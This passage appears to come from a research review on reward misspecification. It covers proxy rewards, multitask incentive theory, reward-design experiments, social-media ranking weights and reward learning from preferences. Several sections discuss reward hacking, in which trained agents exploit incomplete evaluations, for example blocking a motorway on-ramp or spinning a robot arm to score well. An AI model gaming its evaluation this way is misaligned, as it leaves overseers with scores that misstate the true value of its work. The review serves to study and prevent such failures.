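Suppose the true value is the sum of four attributes, subject to the constraint exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4. The resources needed to raise an attribute increase steeply as it grows, while lowering one that is already low frees hardly any. The best state has all four attributes at 0, for a total of 0.

The compactness condition holds because no attribute can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, so a state worth at least u cannot have any attribute below u − 4.16. Proposition 1 does not cover this example, because the resources needed for an extra unit of an attribute tend to zero as the attribute falls without limit, but its conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

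When the proxy is the sum of k attributes, the robot lowers the other 4 − k to the floor b and divides the remaining resources equally among the k. Each of the k attributes then reaches ln[(4 − (4 − k)·exp(b))/k]. The table gives the regret for three values of b.

| Attributes in the proxy | Regret, floor −1 | Regret, floor −5 | Regret, floor −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 13.62 | 28.61 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 8.62 | 18.61 |
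| 3 | 0.43 | 4.14 | 9.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each added attribute lowers regret, whatever the floor, but a robot with an incomplete proxy can still do worse than one left switched off. For example, if all four attributes start at −0.5, the starting state is worth −2. With a floor of −5, a robot that knows about three of the four attributes ends in a state worth −4.14. With a floor of −1, even a one-attribute proxy improves slightly on the starting state. The regret from an incomplete proxy also has no upper limit, because with three attributes in the proxy, lowering the floor by one unit adds almost one unit of regret.

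True value improves steadily down each column because the attributes outside the proxy are already at their floors. This happens when the true value is a sum of separate terms and the proxy includes some of them unchanged. When the designer adds an attribute to the proxy, those still outside stay at their floors, so they cannot get worse. The robot could still choose its old final state, so it moves only if the attributes now in the proxy gain in total. True value therefore cannot fall. It could fall in the delivery robot example because the one-feature proxy had, by luck, left pedestrian safety at a good level, from which it could get worse.

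This suggests that adding a correct term to a proxy is safe when the system is already sacrificing everything outside that proxy. If the neglected attributes are still in good shape, adding the term may start their decline.

Including an attribute at the wrong weight can be far better than leaving it out. Suppose the designer adds the fourth attribute at a tenth of its true weight. The robot lets it fall only to −2.05, because below that level even the tiny penalty outweighs the few resources freed. Regret is then 1.28, whether the floor is −5, −10 or −100. With the attribute missing, regret is 4.14 when the floor is −5. So in tasks of this kind, a designer who knows that something matters but not how much should still give it some weight.

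That advice depends on the rest of the proxy having the right form. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy may respond to every attribute and still simplify what people value. Cross and colleagues build a related model and find a condition under which such proxies can be catastrophic, meaning that any sufficiently powerful optimiser drives the true value to its minimum.

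They show that in a finite world, a proxy can be catastrophic with very little error. If no state is perfect (a true value of 1) and the states are not all equally good, a proxy that matches the true values exactly in every state but one can be catastrophic. With a thousand states, that is 99.9% agreement. If a hundred of the thousand states are perfect and the true values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must get at least 101 states wrong, so the designer can tolerate errors in up to a hundred.

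Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. The true values are 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and collide. A proxy that has the first three values right but assigns 1 to the crash leads to a regret of 0.9. This is a worst case. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies can pass a test of average agreement, but their proof doesn't show how often training produces them.

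### Paying for what can be measured

Unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, employees often have their own reasons to protect what a proxy omits. Economists have studied how measuring part of employees' work affects the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills that appear on tests, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

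Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the opponents can be right. In their model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The worker enjoys working up to a certain total amount of time and doesn't care how it is divided, so with no bonus the employer can just ask for a sensible division. The worker needs an incentive to work longer than that.

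They apply this to a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worth nothing without these unmeasured qualities. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. Even a small bonus makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on quality, so the contractor stops attending to quality altogether.

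For example, suppose the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours spent on quality and the hours spent on speed, and the contractor willingly works ten hours. At a fixed wage, five hours on each gives a value of 5. With a small bonus for speed, the contractor spends all ten hours on speed, and the value is 0. Rewarding speed alone is therefore worse than rewarding neither feature, even though the homeowner wants speed and the bonus measures it correctly.

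The result changes if the tasks compete less directly. Suppose an extra hour of teaching either basic or higher-order skills is worth 1 to a school, and the test measures basic skills without error. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces c hours of higher-order teaching, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of 1 − c. With c = 0.5, the bonus should be half the value of basic skills. If basic skills make higher-order skills easier to teach, so that c = −0.5, it should be 1.5 times that value. The best weight for a measured feature therefore equals its true weight only when it has no effect on the unmeasured ones.

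Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that companies act as if they knew this. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force instead of independent representatives paid on commission. In fast food, franchisees of chains such as McDonald's and Burger King pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on profit or sales. Franchisees have a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they own it, so giving them a strong incentive to sell is less dangerous. This evidence is indirect because it shows which contracts firms choose, not what would have happened under different ones.

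Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can split many small tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks, because the second worker does those.

### Why the weights need adjusting

A second economic model is more favourable to adding measures. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie introduced it in 1994, and *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) uses a version in which neither side minds risk. A worker chooses how much of each action to take, and the cost of the work is half the sum of the squared actions. The employer's true objective is a weighted sum of the actions, and each performance measure is also a weighted sum of the actions, plus noise. The employer chooses the weights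 on the measures to maximise the true objective minus the cost of the work.

Congruity is the share of the surplus from a complete measure that the employer obtains with the best weights. It equals the squared cosine of the angle between the true objective and the closest objective that the available measures can express, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Adding a measure can't reduce congruity, because the employer can give the new measure zero weight. Budde proves that each added measure strictly raises congruity if none duplicates the others and the full set is balanced, meaning that no action can change one measure without changing another measure or the true objective. The size of each increase depends on which measures are already in use.

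The guarantee requires choosing new weights each time a feature is added, and using the true weights may not be enough. Consider a news app with two actions, improving articles (a₁) and sending notifications (a₂). Article quality is a₁, engagement is 3a₂, and the effect on readers' trust is −2a₂. The designer values all three equally, so the true reward is a₁ + a₂. The system maximises its proxy minus the cost of the actions. Regret is how far the true reward minus that same cost falls below its maximum.

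| Proxy | a₁ | a₂ | True reward minus cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quality + engagement | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Quality + ⅓ engagement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality + engagement + trust | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding engagement to the proxy at its true weight quadruples the regret. Adding it at a third of that weight eliminates the regret, even though the proxy still omits trust, because the lower weight accounts for the trust that each notification destroys.

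A designer who writes down what each feature is worth will choose the harmful weight, but a reward model fitted to people's overall judgements may learn the better one. In data where notifications always affect engagement and trust in these proportions, a regression of overall value on quality and engagement gives engagement a coefficient of exactly ⅓. That weight is right only while the proportions hold, and it will be too high if the system starts raising engagement in ways that reduce trust more for the same gain.

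### Coverage and the agent's own motivation

Wang and Huang (2026) apply multitask theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an AI agent's work has N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation used in training covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N dimensions, and effort on each one raises its quality with diminishing returns.

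If wᵢ is the true weight of a dimension and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered dimension, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to goals the agent shares with the designer. When λ is close to 1, the agent pursues little beyond its score, much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. When λ is close to 0, it does what the designer wants regardless of the evaluation.

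Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 states that when K is less than N, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an uncovered dimension, and the true value of its work is strictly below the best attainable. This is because λ reduces the weight of every uncovered dimension by the same proportion, but reduces the weight of every covered one by less or raises it, so effort shifts towards the covered dimensions.

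The proposition compares partial coverage with the ideal. It does not compare one level of partial coverage with another, so it leaves open whether covering more dimensions helps. An example can settle this. Take ten equally important dimensions with true weights of 1, let quality be the square root of effort, set the effort budget to 1, and give each covered dimension its correct reward weight of 1. The true value of the agent's work, for K covered dimensions, is then

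[K + (10 − K)(1 − λ)] / √[K + (10 − K)(1 − λ)²]

| Dimensions covered | True value, λ = 0.5 | True value, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 3.051 | 1.820 |
| 3 | 2.982 | 2.112 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 2.447 |
| 9 | 3.124 | 3.032 |
| 10 | 3.162 | 3.162 |

With λ = 0.5, the loss grows until the evaluation covers three dimensions, and then shrinks. Every level of partial coverage is worse than no coverage. With λ = 0.9, covering the first dimension causes nearly all the harm, reducing the true value by 42%, and covering each additional dimension helps.

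When the designer covers a fourth dimension, its weight becomes correct relative to the three already covered, but too high relative to the six still uncovered. The loss rises at first because each addition draws effort away from many uncovered dimensions, and falls later because there are more covered dimensions to share the effort with. With three covered dimensions and λ = 0.5, each of them gets 21% of the effort and each of the other seven gets 5%, when all should get 10%.

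In a proof about agents with many tools, Wang and Huang infer from Proposition 1 that distortion always grows as coverage falls. These figures contradict that inference if distortion means the loss of true value. True value rises from 2.982 to 3.051 when the number of covered dimensions falls from three to one. This comparison doesn't involve zero coverage, which their definitions exclude.

The example also shows a limit of Wang and Huang's distortion index, which is the weight the agent acts on divided by the true weight. They propose calculating it before deployment to find out which qualities an agent will neglect. When the dimensions are equally important and equally hard to produce, as here, the index ranks them correctly by effort. But Wang and Huang also state that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. In the example, however,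 lowering the reward weights of the three covered dimensions from 1 to 0.9 still leaves each with about 20% of the effort, twice the ideal. The designer would have to lower the weights much further to restore the balance. At a reward weight of 0.1, the true value recovers to 3.159. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage teaches the same lesson, that a weak incentive may be better than a strong one when a measure is very incomplete.

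A single score can direct the agent's effort correctly if it responds to each dimension in the right proportion. The true reward is also a single number, and maximising it causes no distortion. Wang and Huang's claim that a reward model that gives one overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the model is inside, is therefore debatable.

### Is the agent's motivation fixed?

The good result at zero coverage comes from assuming that the agent uses its whole budget even if the evaluation rewards nothing, and that its own goals already have exactly the right proportions. For an AI system, zero coverage means leaving the reference policy as it is. The table therefore shows that training on a partial reward can spoil an already well-balanced policy, but it gives no reason to expect a good policy from an untrained system.

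Training can also make a system more capable overall, but this example rules that out by fixing the budget. True value in the example grows with the square root of the budget. With three dimensions covered and λ = 0.5, training would have to raise the effective budget by 12% to match the true value achieved with no coverage. With one dimension covered and λ = 0.9, it would have to triple the budget. A partial reward is therefore easiest to justify when the starting policy is weak and there is much to gain from extra effort.

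A fixed λ is harder to defend. Wang and Huang describe λ as a feature of behaviour, which researchers could estimate by comparing how an agent acts with and without evaluation. They also expect it to change, because developers keep training models on corrections they previously enforced from outside, and models absorb some of these as habits. Broader coverage could lower λ if an agent that learns to respect many of the designer's concerns generalises to the others. In the example, going from one covered dimension to three lowers the true value if λ stays at 0.5, but leaves it unchanged if λ falls to 0.42. Training could also raise λ if the agent learns that only the score counts. A slight rise would make the same expansion in coverage more harmful.

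Wang and Huang don't measure λ, so a designer can't use the model to determine which of these effects is larger. In the model, lowering λ helps more when the evaluation covers fewer dimensions. Reducing λ from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 1.23 to the true value with one dimension covered, but only 0.09 with nine covered. Over this range, better coverage and better motivation act as substitutes, although Wang and Huang call them complements, because the less an evaluation covers, the more the true value depends on what the agent would do anyway.

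*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that firms do best to hire managers who care more than the firm does about the things it measures poorly. The firm can then strongly reward what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to prevent neglect of the rest. The paper uses this result to explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often hire chief executives who share those goals, yet tie little of the executives' pay to them.

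## What happens when terms are added to a hand-written reward?

Designers who write a reward by hand seldom know the inputs to these economic models, such as λ or the full list of true weights. They usually write a few terms, train an agent, watch what it does, and edit the reward. Experiments on this practice rarely add correct terms one at a time, and most compare a faulty reward with a complete one or test ways of setting the weights.

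### Missing terms and wrong weights

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on four simulated tasks: driving automated cars on a motorway, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game River Raid. For each of nine faulty proxies, they trained networks of different sizes and measured their true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

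| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell as networks grew? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong stand-in | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes | Yes |
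| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | No term for political cost | Missing term | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No | No |
| River Raid | Surviving with few shots replaces the game score | Wrong stand-in | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Wrong stand-in | Yes | No |

The clearest missing term is the political cost of pandemic restrictions. The larger networks learned to tighten restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scores well on health and the economy, but strict rules are unpopular when the public sees no danger.

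In the insulin task, the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, while the proxy is a medical measure of risk. Larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost the patient more overall. Adding a cost term to the proxy would not be enough, because it would have to replace the risk term.

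In four of the five harmful cases, true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. When the proxy was average speed, for example, small networks let an automated car merge onto the motorway, and only larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation. A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of the drop.

Three of the four wrong weights did no harm as the networks grew, but four of the other five faults did harm. This fits the earlier calculation, in which including a term at a tenth of its true weight was much better than leaving it out. But the sample is small, and at least one of the harmless results depends on how long training lasts. When Pan and colleagues trained a River Raid agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then fell.

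They also found that proxy and true reward were usually strongly and positively correlated, even when training on the proxy did harm, so a high correlation doesn't show that a missing term is unimportant. The researchers also couldn't reliably detect the damage afterwards by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

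### When the term is there but weighs too little

Published rewards for self-driving cars often give the most important term far too little weight. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and examined the rewards in ten of them closely. Eight of the ten rewards have only three to five terms. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward should cover, including progress, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and passengers' experience. None of the ten has a term for fuel or wear.

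They devised eight checks for finding flaws in a reward, most of which a designer can apply without training an agent. Four detect definite faults:

- terms that guide behaviour in an unsafe way
- a preference for outcomes that people agree are worse
- too much tolerance of risk
- loopholes that a trained policy exploits

The other four are warning signs: missing terms, overlapping terms, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

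One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

Most of these rewards did penalise collisions. One gave a car up to 1 point per simulator frame for speed, 0.5 for overtaking, −0.25 for changing lanes and −10 for a collision. Ten frames at top speed therefore offset a crash. The crash also ends the drive, so the car loses any later reward, but this is still a very small penalty.

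A third check works out how much risk a reward tolerates. It finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

score(parked) = p · score(success) + (1 − p) · score(crash)

In Knox and colleagues' illustration, these scores are −5, 10 and −10, which gives p = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If the trip is 1 km long and each crash happens halfway, the reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 0.83 km per collision. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would favour driving by a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

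A designer might deliberately keep the crash penalty low, because an untrained agent that receives a large penalty for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. To find the true weights, they propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

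Adding terms can also distort the weights. If a reward already penalises collisions and the designer adds a penalty for repair costs, the reward counts collision damage to the car twice. The designer has to take repair costs out of the collision term rather than delete either term, because the collision term also covers injuries to people and the repair term also covers wear from rough driving.

### Terms that tell the agent how to do the task

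Many added terms reward behaviour that usually leads to what the designer wants, rather than the outcome itself. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. Such terms can speed up learning, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team noticed that its racing cars took poor lines through bends because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

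Knox and colleagues argue that terms for real outcomes are safer, because trading some of one outcome for more of another can raise the total. This is true only if the weights are right and nothing important is missing. The news app in the previous section lost value when its designer added a term for engagement, even though engagement was a real outcome and the term had its true weight.

Researchers generally add and adjust terms by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked this way. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward design received too little attention in autonomous driving.

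Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

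The true reward was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

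One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the four states sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand by the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns about 3 points on the way there and 9 while eating, then loses about 9 on the walk back, when the agent is thirsty. The whole trip earns roughly 2 points in about 28 steps, while drinking for the same time earns more than 8. On about six trips in ten, the agent will also become thirsty before it reaches the food.

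Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. A term with the right sign and a plausible size can therefore still ruin the policy, because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked them by true performance. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. In the study with people, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm.

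Shaping sometimes helps. In earlier research on a version of this task that never ends, the best reward gave some credit for drinking. But when Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards written by participants, the plain true reward came first under two of the four algorithms. They recommend that designers write one reward to define the task and another to help the agent learn it, so that nobody mistakes the second for the goal.

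### Setting weights in one environment at a time

Each new term adds a weight that has to work everywhere the agent will operate. A change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one kitchen may spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and then combined these rewards into one. The method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the true one.

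Ratner and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward for an environment if the behaviour it produces there has a high true reward:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The number β measures how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across environments shows which true rewards fit all the evidence. The robot then plans with the average of those rewards.

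For example, suppose that the reward written for one environment sends the robot over four squares of grass instead of two squares of rock. This suggests that rock is more than twice as bad as grass. The reward written for another environment sends it over one square of rock instead of five of grass, so rock is probably less than five times as bad. Together, the two rewards narrow down the ratio, even though neither designer had to find it exactly.

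Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people on a grid world with five kinds of terrain and with 60 people on a simulated robot arm. The arm's reward had four features: its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In follow-up tests on a wider range of grid worlds, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret.

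Separate rewards worked better when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, both methods were easy, and with all five, the designer had to balance every feature each time anyway. This pattern was clearest in how easy people found the task. The differences in time and regret were weaker and were not significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

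All these participants had the complete list of features and could see the path the robot was supposed to take. The results therefore show that people can set the weights of a richer reward more accurately if they consider fewer terms at once, but not what happens when a relevant feature is missing from the list.

### Learning the missing part from preferences

A designer who can't name the missing term may still recognise bad behaviour. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, described earlier, uses such judgements on pairs of runs, one from the current policy and one from a reference policy, to learn a correction, g:

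new reward = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The correction is a neural network, so it can respond to combinations of circumstances that no hand-written term covers. In the pandemic task, for example, the network could learn much of what the missing political term would have covered if it were trained on enough preferences against strict rules at low infection rates.

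If the total rewards of two runs are R₁ and R₂, the method assumes a person prefers the first run with probability 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). It then adjusts g to make the observed preferences likely.

Many corrections would fit the same preferences. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run that blocks the on-ramp and 6 to one that lets cars merge, but people prefer the second. The correction could raise the second score or lower the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalise changes to the preferred run's score, so the method tends to lower the score of the other run. When the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, they penalise changes to both scores. These penalties fade over time, in case the proxy's fault is that it scores good behaviour too low.

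This approach suits the problem Buckman and colleagues identified, in which a single large overestimate can cause more regret than many underestimates. But it works only if the faulty behaviour appears during training, where people can compare it with something better.

The regret guarantee described earlier also requires preferences to follow the formula above. In the simpler case where the method knows how the environment works, the guarantee limits total regret over T rounds with d features to an amount proportional to d√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Average regret per round is then at most proportional to d/√T. As with learners that imitate an expert, extra features have a drawback. Doubling their number quadruples the rounds needed to guarantee the same average regret.

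The version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested has no such guarantee, because the theorem requires the method to switch to more informative pairs of policies when necessary, and finding those pairs is impractical in complex tasks. A weaker theorem applies to the tested version. If preferences are noiseless and the learned reward fits all of them, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing.

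The experiments used three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and a grid world in which the agent waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues swapped the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health risk the true reward. After two corrections, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than rewards learned from scratch in three of the four tasks, and about equally good ones in traffic. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative in all four. With enough preferences, learning from scratch could sometimes catch up, but its performance was much less stable.

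Adding a flexible correction was not enough by itself. Another method learned the same kind of correction without the extra penalties, and it compared the runs where its predictions were most uncertain instead of using the reference policy. It improved much less. Repair still worked well with a random reference policy, so the comparison runs didn't need to be good.

These results come from three training runs per method, with preferences simulated using the true reward. Real people might judge long runs less consistently. The repaired reward could also still fail under more optimization. Longer training on it maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually reduced performance in the insulin task.

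### Adding signals to a social media feed

Social media platforms have added terms to hand-written scores for years. A feed typically ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that a user will click or comment, often with hundreds of other terms and adjustments. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence on what happens when platforms add signals of quality or satisfaction. They drew on public sources, leaked documents and a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

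The benefits of an added term can take months or years to appear. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users, including terms that penalized clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A test lasting a few weeks could have led either company to reject a useful term.

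Quality terms help because engagement and quality often conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike those posts. A score without a quality term therefore favours some of the posts that users value least.

Asking users directly can also help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would say a political post was worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it added a prediction of whether users would dislike a post, based on signals such as clicks on the "hide" button. The share of posts that users rated as worth their time rose, as did other survey measures, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

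These measures are still partial substitutes for the true reward. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. In experiments, large changes to ranking have usually shifted broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The effects may be too small or too slow for these experiments to detect, so there is much stronger evidence that richer scores improve content quality and long-term use than that they improve users' lives.

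Facebook's emoji reactions show how an added signal can backfire. The company added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions to the "like" button. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted each of these reactions as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger emotional impression. The reactions did carry information, but giving them all the same positive weight ignored the difference between love and anger.

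The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a Facebook staff member who warned that the change might lead feeds to show more controversial posts than agreeable ones and could encourage spam, abuse and clickbait.

Reason (2021) objects that the formula boosted "love" reactions just as much, and that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. This is a fair reply to the claim that the formula mainly promoted anger, but a feed ranks individual posts, so the totals can hide the effect on posts that attract unusual amounts of anger. If only likes and reactions counted, a post with 300 angry reactions would score 1,500 and outrank one with 1,000 likes. Anger may also help a post spread. A study of Mexican news on Facebook, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that angry reactions were more strongly linked to resharing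 than the other reactions it examined.

The Cato Institute notes that Facebook eventually reduced the weight of "angry" to zero. The blog post *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that this had no effect on engagement. If so, the extra weight on anger wasn't needed for engagement, the goal that had justified it.

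## What happens when a learned reward sees more features?

Facebook's engineers set the weight of each reaction by hand. A reward model learns such weights from examples, so its designer mainly chooses the inputs. Including every available measurement can make the policy far worse than using fewer, because in practice training often fails to give the useless ones a weight of zero.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

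Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, in which a person picks the better of two robot runs or two answers to a prompt. To turn these choices into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model (1952), in which a person prefers a run that leads by D in total reward with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)). A run with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a run with a lead of 3 has a 95% chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this formula to fit their corrections.

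Several rewards may fit the same choices equally well, and extra inputs increase their number. Suppose a robot arm has to reach a target. Let x measure how close it gets and z how fast its joints move, and let the true reward be x. If one run in every recorded pair is one unit higher than the other on both x and z, then the rewards x, z and ½x + ½z all give that run a 73% probability of being chosen. No amount of such data can distinguish these rewards. A reward model that receives only x can't mistakenly reward joint speed.

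The mistake matters once a policy can make x and z differ. Suppose the arm can either reach the target (x = 3, z = 3) or spin wildly without reaching it (x = −2, z = 10). The reward ½x + ½z is 3 for reaching and 4 for spinning, so the arm spins, and the regret is 3 − (−2) = 5.

Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated, but when the correlation is strong, learning their weights still takes many more comparisons. If the differences in x and z have a correlation of ρ, learning each weight to a given precision takes roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many comparisons as it would with uncorrelated inputs. That is about 5 times as many at ρ = 0.9 and 50 times at ρ = 0.99.

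### Accurate rewards, failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks. A robot had to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (the standard Reacher test), feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they chose a true reward, trained an expert policy on it, and mixed in random actions at different rates to produce 324 runs of varying quality. They paired every run with every other, giving 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better run in each. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labeled pairs, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

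The network's inputs included everything needed to determine the true reward, along with measurements that had no effect on that reward. Regret in the table is relative to the policy trained on the true reward, which is assumed to be the best available. Each task has its own reward scale, so the regrets aren't comparable across rows.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Regret |
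|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 37 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 156 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 296 |

In every task, the learned reward scored the policy trained on it above the policy trained on the true reward (45.0 to 3.4 in Reacher), so poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures. More pairs of the same kind didn't solve the problem either. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Reacher only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13 to −43.

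The Reacher arm had learned to fold up and spin, much like the arm in the example above. In the training runs, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the network learned a small positive weight on it. This weight hardly mattered at the speeds in the data. Reinforcement learning then found a policy that spun the arm far faster than in those runs, and at those speeds the joint speed term had more effect on the learned reward than everything else.

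Eight of the 13 numbers that the Reacher network received were distractors, including the joint speeds, the joint angles and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues removed the distractors step by step and found that the policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence about which inputs were irrelevant, but not enough for the network to ignore them.

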